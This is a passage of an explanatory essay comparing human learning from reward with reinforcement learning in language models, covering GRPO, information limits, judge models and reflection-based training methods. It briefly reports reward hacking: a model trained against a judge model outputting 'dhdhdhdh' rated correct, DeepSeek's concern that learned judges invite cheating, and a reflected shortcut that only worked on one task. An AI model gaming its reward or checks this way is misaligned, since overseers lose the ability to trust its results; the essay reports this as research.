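| Any rule for combining the latest reward with the old value | 60.8% |
| The same, plus the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| A flexible memory of past rewards and a separate one of past choices | 68.3% |
| Everything, with no imposed structure | 68.3% |

Letting the model use any formula made almost no difference, because the network learned a rule very close to the standard one. The problem was that the model could keep only one number to summarize each option's past rewards.

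Suppose the conventional model starts by valuing an option at 50 and moves its estimate halfway towards each reward. The estimate ends at 52.5 if the option pays 40 and then 60, but at 62.5 if it pays 80 and then 60. The model therefore favours the option whose payments are falling. When the latest reward was the same, however, people were more likely to stay with an option that had just improved, as if they expected the improvement to continue.

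People also chose the same option about seven times in a row on average, and sometimes tried all four in turn. The model with the flexible memory reproduced both patterns fairly well, while models based on running values produced them too rarely. Trying every option once before settling on one looks more like a deliberate search than a response to the last reward.

The conventional model still achieved about four fifths of the best network's improvement over guessing. Some of the quantities stored in the flexible model also changed in small steps after each reward, so it still involved some gradual averaging. Because Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, part of the flexible model's advantage could come from recognising different types of player, though their checks suggested that this didn't explain the main results.

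Both Collins and Eckstein's team use memory to explain much of the behavior that researchers had attributed to running estimates of value. Collins's habit process is simpler than a value learner, though, while the memory in the Eckstein model is richer than one. These details are harder to reconcile, partly because Collins's players looked for a fixed right answer and the players in the other study tracked payments that kept changing.

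### Evidence for automatic value learning

It would be surprising if value learning played no part, given the recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons and the difficulties of Parkinson's patients. Collins discusses several ways to reconcile such findings with hers. Brain circuits for value learning might be active without influencing choices much in these experiments, or they might support the conscious use of feedback in working memory. Some dopamine signals also resemble her habit process more than a value learner. One such signal, in the tail of the mouse striatum, strengthens whatever the animal did.

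*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) defends value learning against another explanation of people's choices. In the two-step task, a player might treat "left, then right" as a single action, like a pianist playing a familiar run of notes. If that sequence wins, she may repeat it all, whichever screen appears in between. This would look model-free even if she had chosen the sequence by planning. In two experiments that separated these possibilities, people did choose whole sequences by planning, but they also showed model-free learning that this couldn't explain.

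A more recent experiment found that people learned from rewards they knew were uninformative. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, told some of their players a story about a wizard who buys coloured leaves. The wizard's taste in colours changes over time, and the wind decides whether a leaf lands on the left or the right, so only the colour matters. Players had to answer every question about these rules correctly before they could start.

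Ben-Artzi and colleagues looked at rounds in which both leaves had different colours from those in the round before, so the last result gave no useful information about them. Players who had heard the story picked the same side again 47% of the time after a reward and 44% after no reward. Both figures are below half because people tended to switch sides anyway. Players who received the same rules without the story showed a slightly larger gap, 48% against 43%.

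The effect was small, at three percentage points, but hard to eliminate. In another experiment, 158 people played on three consecutive days, and the effect was, if anything, larger on the third day. It also appeared when the experimenters reversed the rules so that position mattered and colour didn't. People who showed it more strongly made worse choices and earned less. Ben-Artzi and colleagues even found it when they reanalysed data from a two-step task with the kind of story instructions that had seemed to make people purely model-based.

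A misunderstanding of the rules is an unlikely explanation, and so is deliberate use of working memory, since people with a larger working memory showed the effect less. A habit that took no account of outcomes wouldn't explain the effect either, because it depended on the reward. Collins's account might be extended to explain it, though, since in her best model for truthful feedback a success could strengthen a habit more than a failure did.

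The experiment is good evidence that some learning from reward happens whether or not people want it to. But this learning had only a slight influence on choices. For players who had heard the story, the estimated weight on side of the screen, which was irrelevant, was about 6%, with the rest on colour.

### From pressing keys to solving problems

Mowshowitz disagrees with Karpathy because assuming that people use reinforcement learning on intellectual tasks helps him predict their behaviour and his own. He adds that people are smarter about it than a pure reinforcement learner, since they also choose what to practise and learn from. His success at prediction is weak evidence for any particular learning process. Collins's simulations show that someone who combines a little memory with habit can behave very much like someone who learns values, so an observer could predict both equally well.

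His view is easier to defend if reinforcement learning includes any learning from success and failure, because people plainly learn that way when they solve problems. It also has some support if planning counts as reinforcement learning. The results on automatic learning suggest that rewards can affect people's choices even when they understand the task. But none of this shows that people learn mathematics or programming mainly by repeating whatever was rewarded, and the experiments with clearer instructions make that less likely.

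However, the experiments are only indirect evidence about such subjects. With six pictures and three keys, Collins's players had 18 pairings to learn about, and each picture came up at least ten times. A student looking for a proof cannot list her possible next steps and may never be in the same position again. She also has to think of an option before she can learn its value, whereas the experiments gave players all their options.

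Reward could still matter at a more general level. Collins cites research in which people and animals seem to apply simple value learning to categories and actions they have worked out by reasoning. Similarly, a student who has often succeeded by trying small cases first might come to do so without thinking, even on an unfamiliar problem. She would then choose her method by reinforcement and carry it out by reasoning.

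To test this, an experimenter could reward students at random for using one of two methods they know are equally good, much as the wind and the wizard rewarded one side of the screen. If, on new problems, the students then preferred the method that had been rewarded more, that would be direct evidence of reinforcement learning in intellectual work.

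## How does reinforcement learning in language models differ from human practice?

Rewards definitely shape how a language model solves problems, because engineers write the rule by which rewards change the model, but it is uncertain how much they shape the way a student does. The model also attempts each problem many times, while a student makes far fewer attempts and usually learns more from each one than just whether her answer was right.

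### What happens before the rewards

Reinforcement learning is normally the last of three kinds of training. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Karpathy calls the result autocomplete, because it continues a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Engineers then train the model to imitate good answers. Karpathy told Patel he was amazed that so little of this second training turned autocomplete into an assistant that kept its knowledge from pretraining.

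The model then practises on tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. It usually gets an outcome reward, a single score at the end of each attempt.

Training with rewards comes last because rewards alone are a very inefficient way to learn a language from nothing. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The capital of France is" by guessing among 100,000 words. In pretraining, it is given the right word immediately. With rewards alone, it would need about 100,000 guesses on average to earn its first reward.

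The middle stage is less essential. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It made about 5.3 million attempts at questions over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The company therefore started the main model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It later added a round of imitation with about 800,000 examples between two rounds of reinforcement learning.

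### One score for every word

Most reinforcement learning in language models uses some version of the policy-gradient rule:

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t}\big)$$

$x$ is the problem and $G$ is the number of attempts at it. Attempt $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, $y_{i,t}$ is the token in position $t$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that token with its current weights $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of the logarithm of this probability is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. $A_i$ is the attempt's score. A positive score makes the attempt's tokens more likely next time, and a negative score makes them less likely. $\eta$ is the step size, as in the small network that learned about robins and penguins.

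DeepSeek's method calculates the score by comparing an attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The standard deviation, std, measures how much the rewards vary. The mean plays roughly the same role as expected reward in the brain's prediction error.

Karpathy's example was a maths problem attempted 100 times, with three right answers and 97 wrong ones. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean reward is 0.03 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.03\times0.97}\approx0.171$. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of $0.97/0.171\approx+5.7$ and each wrong one a score of $-0.03/0.171\approx-0.18$.

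The score $A_i$ is the same for every token in the attempt. Suppose one of the three successful attempts starts with 300 words on a substitution that leads nowhere, then solves the problem by factorising. The tokens in the substitution get +5.7, the same as those in the factorising. One of the failed attempts may be correct until a slip in the last line, but every token in it gets −0.18.

Karpathy objected that people review their solutions instead, and would never make hundreds of attempts at one problem. Models do review their work during an attempt. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer answers in which it checked steps and tried other approaches, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. But this review is reasoning over the current input. After the attempt, the learning rule uses only the score to decide what to strengthen, even if the model has written down exactly where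 it went wrong.

### Supervision through a straw

Karpathy described this kind of training as "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields only one number. The amount of information in that number depends on how surprising it is. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its outcome carries on average

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. At a success rate of 50%, each outcome carries 1 bit, the maximum. At Karpathy's 3%, it carries only 0.19 bits, because failure is nearly certain in advance. All hundred attempts together provide about 19 bits.

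In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. He estimates that a model in pretraining can learn roughly 3 bits from each token. When an attempt at a hard problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning offers less than 0.0001 bits per token. An attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or more might use a million tokens.

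The basketball players in headphones also got little information from each attempt. For a player who makes 31% of her shots, hearing "hit" or "miss" gives about 0.89 bits. But a shot is a single brief movement, so it has far fewer parts to sort into good and bad than a language model's response does.

An error message is more informative than a score. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that crashes with a message that it divided by zero on line 73, along with the input that caused the crash. If the program has 128 lines, each equally likely to be at fault, the line number alone provides 7 bits. A worked correction of 500 tokens might carry 1,500 bits at Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, though many of those would concern wording rather than mathematics. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*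 (Song, Chen et al., 2026) describes written criticism as more informative than a score and easier to produce than a full demonstration. Both teams have trained models on written feedback.

The model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt at it fails, because all the rewards are equal and every score is zero. With a 3% success rate and DeepSeek's 16 attempts per question, this would happen 61% of the time.

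### Why it works anyway

R1-Zero's results show that a reward based on the final answer carries enough information to be useful. One reason is that comparing attempts cancels much of the noise. Suppose three of a hundred attempts succeed, and each success scores +5.7 while each failure scores about −0.18. These scores add up to zero, so a phrase that appears in every attempt gets a total of zero. A bad substitution that appears in one successful attempt and 60 failed ones gets about −5, so training makes it less likely despite the +5.7 from the successful attempt. A step that appears in all three successful attempts and only ten failed ones gets about +15, so training makes it more likely.

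With only three successes, accidents are still common. If half of all attempts contain some useless step, there is a one in eight chance that all three successful ones do, and the rule would then strengthen that step. But this is unlikely to happen on most other problems, and R1-Zero's training included more than 330,000 such groups of attempts. Averaging over that many groups reduces the effect of accidents, but it can't remove a consistent error, such as a faulty argument that often gives the right answer.

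A small amount of information can also be enough if the model only has to choose among things it can already do. In principle, 19 bits can pick out one of about 500,000 equally likely options. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes an experiment consistent with this. The company trained a Meta model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, which could provide at most 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on with about 3 million adjustable numbers, while leaving the model's own weights unchanged, improved the model as much as training all 8 billion weights. In imitation training, by contrast, small add-ons did worse than full training once there was a lot to learn.

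*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an admittedly speculative blog post, argues that the few bits reinforcement learning provides are valuable because they all concern success at the task. Pretraining provides far more bits, but most of them help the model predict words that make no difference to the result. The post adds that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains within ten training steps, but couldn't teach a model language from scratch. Ord similarly accepts that some of the information in pretraining has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

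The same argument helps explain why people seem to learn video games so much faster than machines. Older game-playing programs started from nothing and needed enormous amounts of play to learn simple games that a person picks up in minutes. The person already knows how to see and act, and only has to adjust to the game. In this respect, a pretrained language model is more like the person than like the older programs.

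Finally, a model can use attempts less efficiently than a person because it can make far more of them. A person working on one problem an hour without a break would need about 600 years to make 5.3 million attempts. A model can make many attempts at once and does not get tired.

This advantage may have limits. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from data on OpenAI's models that developers need 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more computing on each answer. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this estimate is based on limited data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

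### Why not score every step?

A teacher who marks a student's working can give credit for a good start and point to the line where it went wrong. Engineers would like to do the same for models by rewarding each step. The rat in the maze gets such a signal at a wrong turn because it has learned a value for each position. It can learn these values by returning to the same corner many times, but a model may never see the same half-finished proof twice. Engineers have tried giving language models learned value estimates, but according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, simpler methods like DeepSeek's do better.

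A final answer is easy to check against a known answer. There is usually nothing to check a partial solution against, so many labs have used another language model as a judge. Karpathy told Patel that a judge with billions of weights inevitably has some odd weaknesses, and that a model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit them. He thought the method might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

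In one training run he described, the reward suddenly rose so high that the model appeared to have solved every problem. Its answers began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge model rated as certainly correct. Nothing like it had appeared in the judge's training. Engineers can train the judge to reject "dhdhdhdh", but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Students also learn to please examiners, but no student could submit enough nonsense answers to find one that gets full marks.

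DeepSeek ran into similar problems and gave up on step-by-step rewards early in the development of R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and using a model to judge them invites cheating and complicates training when that model has to be retrained. DeepSeek still used learned judges for qualities such as helpfulness, which no simple rule can check. But it used these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final round, because it had found that longer use could lead to cheating.

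### How much does practice add?

When a model solves a problem that it got wrong before reinforcement learning, it may have learned something new or become more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell the difference by giving the original model many attempts and counting the problem as solved if any of them is right.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem in one maths set, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the original model's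 reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

A later experiment, reported in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), used 29 grade-school problems that a smaller model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Even before that training, the model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. Elsewhere in the paper, much of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format, but 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning.

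Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the words responsible for the difference reinforcement learning makes. They took a model with 4 billion weights and a copy trained with rewards, and had the original write answers to 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, at about 4% of positions, they inserted the trained model's choice. They also tested how much of the difference came from the opening word, since the trained model nearly always began with "Alright".

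| How the answer was written | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model alone | 10.0% |
| Original model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same start, with the original model's own top choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The original model thus got about 90% of the benefit from a partner that supplied one token in 25. These tokens had a large effect on what followed, and the answers became almost twice as long. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't work as well, so the placement of such words and what else the model does there must matter. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model and its partner solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, which suggests that training with rewards had removed some of the model's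 useful variety.

Other work also suggests that pretraining is important. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that they could estimate a chess model's performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning from how well it had learned to predict in pretraining. A small model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that models mainly learned to select among ways of reasoning already in their pretraining data, and that no new ones appeared.

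This has a rough parallel in the tutoring data, where students seemed to have learned much of the material before they began to practise.

Making an occasional success reliable can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so few people would say it can do the task. If practice raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time.

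Other evidence suggests that models can also learn new combinations. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned operations such as $f$ and $g$ separately, without seeing them combined. Reinforcement learning then taught them to work out $f(g(x))$, and they could use what they had learned in new settings. Qu also cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning solved more problems, even when they had many attempts. Most models in these comparisons have between 1 and 32 billion weights, while R1 has 671 billion, so the balance between selecting and learning may differ in the largest models.

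Qu argues that the result of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do beforehand. If it sometimes solves the whole problem, rewards make success more frequent. If it lacks one of the necessary skills, it probably needs more teaching first. Other models fall in between, with all the skills but no success in combining them. In Qu's experiments, small models that could carry out every operation reliably failed to improve when none of their attempts at the combination succeeded. After a modest amount of training on worked examples of the combination, they began to succeed occasionally, and rewards then helped a great deal. If a student kept failing, a good teacher would probably also show her a worked example before setting more problems.

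## Does adding reflection make models learn better?

Since 2025, several research teams have had language models learn from error messages and criticism as well as scores, often by having the models review their own attempts in words. The teams mostly report better results than with reinforcement learning (RL) from scores alone.

The lesson can stay as text in instructions that the model reads before each task, or go into the weights so that the model no longer needs to read it. Most of the teams compare their method with DeepSeek's GRPO, called "ordinary RL" below.

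### Lessons kept as text

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a model's instructions, or prompt, without changing its weights. In each cycle, the program picks a prompt from a pool and the model tries a few training tasks with it. An evaluator scores the attempts and, where possible, adds comments, such as a compiler error or an unmet requirement. A language model then uses the prompt, attempts and comments to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt raises the average score on the same tasks, the program tests it on a separate set of tasks and adds it to the pool. When the program reaches its limit on attempts, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the separate set.

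One of the tasks, HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from several articles. The original prompt for the model's second search was one line long. The final prompt included an instruction to search for whatever the first article hinted at but didn't cover. For example, if the article gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

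The table gives results for Qwen3 8B, a model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights. Ordinary RL used 24,000 attempts on each task.

| Task | Before | Ordinary RL | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several articles) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using another model without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
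| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did best on the two tasks that involve searching, where a sentence or two of advice can fix a common mistake. Ordinary RL did better on competition maths, perhaps because there is no comparable advice for solving a hard maths problem.

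GEPA led partly because ordinary RL achieved so little. After 24,000 attempts, RL had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. Counting attempts also leaves out the work of rewriting the prompts. But GEPA used most of its attempts to choose between prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to reach its best results.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an earlier program that optimises instructions and worked examples together. GEPA averaged about seven points higher with both Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The gap was 12 points on AIME 2025 with Qwen3 8B, partly because MIPROv2 lowered the model's score.

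GEPA keeps any prompt that is the best so far on at least one test task, and more often revises those that are best on many. When Agrawal and colleagues had it always revise the prompt with the highest average score, the gain across four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. About half the improvement therefore depended on keeping a varied pool of prompts, which is closer to evolution than to reflection.

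A lesson written as text can help a model other than the one it was developed with. The prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by nine points. But models can also be sensitive to wording that has nothing to do with the lesson. When Agrawal and colleagues set GEPA to lower scores instead of raising them, it found a prompt containing stray facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. This prompt cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

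GEPA improves the prompt, but the model that rewrites the prompt doesn't get better at rewriting. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) trained a model to do this. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the actor, attempted household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld or played MiniHack, a simple grid game. Another copy, the reflector, read three or five of these attempts and wrote new instructions. The actor then retried the same tasks with them, and its average success was the reflector's reward.

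The tests used kinds of tasks that the reflector had not been trained on. When the task was to cool an object and put it somewhere, the actor succeeded 13% of the time with the original instructions. This rose to 42% with instructions from an untrained reflector that had read three attempts, and to 49% with instructions from a trained one. The trained reflector did better than the untrained one in 11 of 12 such comparisons.

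Each of these figures is the score of the best of ten prompts, chosen on the same tasks used for scoring, so luck accounts for some of the jump from 13%. The comparison between the two reflectors is fairer because both had ten tries. But the skill didn't transfer reliably. Shalev and colleagues also took reflectors trained on MiniHack and tested them in ALFWorld. The one that read five attempts at a time beat the untrained model on four of six kinds of task, while the one that read three was worse on all six.

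### Lessons moved into the weights

In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that could use its lessons without having to read them. They took the idea from the educational theorist David Kolb, who described how people learn through a cycle of experience, reflection and experiment.

In this method, the model attempts a task and receives feedback. If the attempt falls short, the model writes a reflection on what to change and tries again with the reflection in its input. The reward for the second attempt also counts as the reward for the reflection. RL then updates the weights using both attempts and the reflection.

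A further step makes the improvement last. If the second attempt $y^{(2)}$ earned a reward, the model trains to produce it from the task $x$ alone, by minimising

$$-\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(2)}\mid x\big)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is again the model's probability for an output. Because the reflection isn't in $x$, the model has to learn to answer without it. This is a form of self-distillation, which means training a model to give the same answers without some extra information as it gives with it.

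Shi and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA and two grid puzzles, Sokoban and FrozenLake. The puzzles used letters for walls, holes and goals, and the model was not told the rules. In FrozenLake, a model might step onto a C, learn that it has fallen into a hole, note that it should avoid C, and cross safely on its second attempt.

Adding reflection raised Qwen3-4B's average reward in Sokoban from 0.06 with ordinary RL to 0.87, out of a maximum of 1. The paper's abstract calls this an 81% gain, but it is 81 percentage points. On HotpotQA, where the model used a search tool, the reward rose from 0.45 to 0.56. The gains were smaller with Olmo 3 7B, whose reward rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in Sokoban and from 0.47 to 0.50 on HotpotQA.

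To keep the amount of computing similar, ordinary RL had ten attempts per task, while the new method had about five first attempts and up to about five retries. The Sokoban puzzles were small, with one box and a solution of at most eight moves. Ordinary RL probably did so badly because it failed every attempt at many of the puzzles. A reflection that leads to even an occasional success gives the model something to learn from.

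Hübotter and colleagues put feedback into the weights without having the model write a reflection. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model first attempts a problem. The same model then acts as its own teacher. It receives the feedback, along with a correct solution if another of its attempts succeeded, and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the original attempt. Each token gets its own score:

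$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $f$ is the feedback, and the other symbols mean the same as before. In one example, a user asks for code that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, then adds that $n$ itself should be left out. The tokens that made the list include $n$ become less likely, while the probabilities of most others barely change. If the probability of one such token fell from 0.8 to 0.1, its score would be about −2.1, and a token whose probability stayed the same would score zero.

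Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench before training, 41.2% after ordinary RL and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached 41.2% with a quarter as many attempts as ordinary RL. However, the model trained on these same problems, using half of the tests later used to score its programs, so these scores don't show how well it would do on new problems.

A separate set of science and tool-use tasks did include new questions. These tasks provided only right-or-wrong scores, so the only help the teacher had was a successful attempt at the same question. After the same training time, SDPO averaged 70.2% and ordinary RL averaged 66.6%. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long on average. In one chemistry answer, the model trained with ordinary RL wrote "Wait" 25 times and wrote that it was going in circles before choosing the wrong option.

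Hübotter and colleagues also compared lessons kept as text with lessons moved into the weights. They gave the model nine very hard problems, one at a time. In one condition, the model kept feedback from its earlier attempts in its input. In the other, SDPO changed the model's weights after every 16 attempts. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts to reach a 22% chance of solving a problem. After 2,750 attempts, it had found a solution 53% of the time, compared with 36% for the model with feedback in its input and 42% for a model that started afresh on each attempt.

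One reason for the difference may be that the input filled up after about a thousand attempts, so the model had to discard its oldest feedback. Hübotter and colleagues compared the methods on only nine problems, and they excluded any that no method solved. Still, SDPO could learn before its first success, which ordinary RL can't do. On most of these problems, the teacher almost never produced a correct answer after seeing the feedback once, but its corrections still gradually led the model to one.

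The feedback can also come from another model. Song and colleagues had Qwen3-235B criticise the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, which then tried again. They measured how often Llama's first attempt at a problem, made without criticism, was correct. On puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, it solved 6% before training and 37% after ordinary RL. It solved 35% after training in which it saw the criticism between attempts but was still trained only with rewards.

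Song and colleagues then trained Llama to give its improved second answers on the first attempt, which raised the score to 80%. Training it to predict the critic's comments, alongside the usual rewards, gave 88%. The gains were much smaller on a standard set of maths problems, where ordinary RL scored 53% and the two methods scored 55% and 57%. The critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, so the gains came partly from learning from a more capable model.

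### When reflection fails

A reflection is useful only if the model can work out what went wrong. *R³L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that developed Experiential RL, measures how often this happens.

In R³L, half of the attempts start from scratch. The model diagnoses each one, identifies the turn where it first went wrong, and restarts from that turn with its own advice. It then trains on the original beginning joined to the new ending, with the advice left out. The update ignores the part that the two attempts share, so good early steps aren't penalized for a later mistake. R³L also gives successful attempts up to three times the usual weight, because failures would otherwise dominate on hard tasks.

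With the same total number of attempts, R³L achieved the best or equal best result in 26 of 27 combinations of model and task. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, success in ALFWorld rose from 72% under ordinary RL to 93% under R³L, and accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 47% to 72%. Qwen3-4B had less room to improve, and gained five percentage points in ALFWorld and about one in maths.

But retries often failed to improve on the first attempt. With Qwen2.5-7B, a retry earned a higher reward 74% of the time in ALFWorld, but only 27% of the time on harder maths and 20% in a simulation of science experiments. At the start of training, the 1.5B model's retries were no better than its first attempts, and it needed a warm-up period to learn to reflect usefully. Size isn't the only factor, because a Llama model twice as large improved only 13% of its attempts in ALFWorld, compared with 65% for the 1.5B model.

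SDPO also works better with more capable models. Its advantage over ordinary RL grew with model size among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and it did worse than ordinary RL on the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teams tested mostly small models, so the results for today's largest models could be better than these experiments suggest.

How much a model gains from reflecting on a failed attempt can depend on which model made the attempt. In *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a failed attempt at a hard problem and asked it to find the errors and solve the problem. Failed attempts by a stronger model helped most. The model's own helped only a little, and those by a weaker model made it less accurate than when it saw no attempt.

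The stronger model's attempts tended to stay correct for longer before a specific error. Both the correct beginning and the error were useful. When Bi and colleagues shuffled the attempt or showed only its wrong answer, accuracy was lower than when solving the problem directly.

ReflectRL trains a model on such failures and gradually phases them out, so that the model ends up solving problems on its own. The average over six maths tests rose from 37.0% with ordinary RL to 42.4%, but more than half of this gain came from one test, Minerva. On three tests outside maths, the average rose from 20.9% to 40.0%. Most of that gain came from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test where the model trained with ordinary RL scored 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Some of the gain therefore probably came from answering in the right format.

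A model can also draw the wrong lesson and then train on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ECOS*. Their model reviews eight attempts at a task and writes a summary of useful advice, called a skill. The model with the skill in its input then acts as teacher to the same model without it, much as in SDPO. A mistake in the skill can enter the weights and affect the next skill.

ECOS checks the teacher against what happened. It estimates the advantage $A$ of each command, such as opening a fridge, by comparing it with other commands the model gave in similar situations. It then multiplies the teacher's influence on that command by

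$$m=1+\operatorname{sign}(d)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{A}{0.5}\right)$$

where $d$ is positive if the skill makes the command more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Suppose the teacher favours a command. If the command worked out well, with $A=0.5$, the teacher's influence rises to 1.76 times its normal level. If it worked out badly, with $A=-0.5$, the influence falls to 0.24. The model also earns a reward for writing skills that favour the better commands.

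By the end of training, only 47% to 53% of the teacher's uncorrected influence agreed with the outcomes of the attempts, about the same as chance. The correction raised this to between 57% and 74%. On new ALFWorld tasks, the model with 3 billion weights did 11.0 points better than with ordinary RL, and the one with 7 billion did 7.6 points better, although training the smaller model took about 30% longer. Both models also started with an advantage, because they had first learned how to reflect from reflections and skills written by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

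Experiential RL had two problems of this kind. The method normally saves successful reflections and shows them to the model when it reflects on later tasks. Olmo's reward in Sokoban was slightly higher without this memory, perhaps because early mistakes had stayed in it. When the model also reflected on its successes, it sometimes wrote down a shortcut that guaranteed success on that task but was useless on others, so Shi and colleagues limited reflection to attempts that had fallen short.

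### Reflection or richer feedback?

Most of these methods give the model information that ordinary RL doesn't, such as error messages and criticism, as well as a chance to reflect on it. The improvement could come from the extra information, with reflection adding little.

Richer feedback helps models learn. Song and colleagues' self-distillation method did worse when they replaced the critic's comments with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's scores over each attempt, so that every token in an attempt got the same score, as in ordinary RL. This version still beat ordinary RL, which suggests that the feedback helps even without more precise credit assignment. Scoring tokens separately improved results further.

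The best evidence for reflection itself comes from Experiential RL. Shi and colleagues tested a version in which the model saw its first attempt and the feedback, along with a general instruction to do better, but didn't write a reflection. The fairest comparison is with the version that reflects but has no memory of earlier tasks:

| Model and task | Ordinary RL | Retry without reflection | Retry with reflection, no memory | Full method |
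|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Olmo 3 7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

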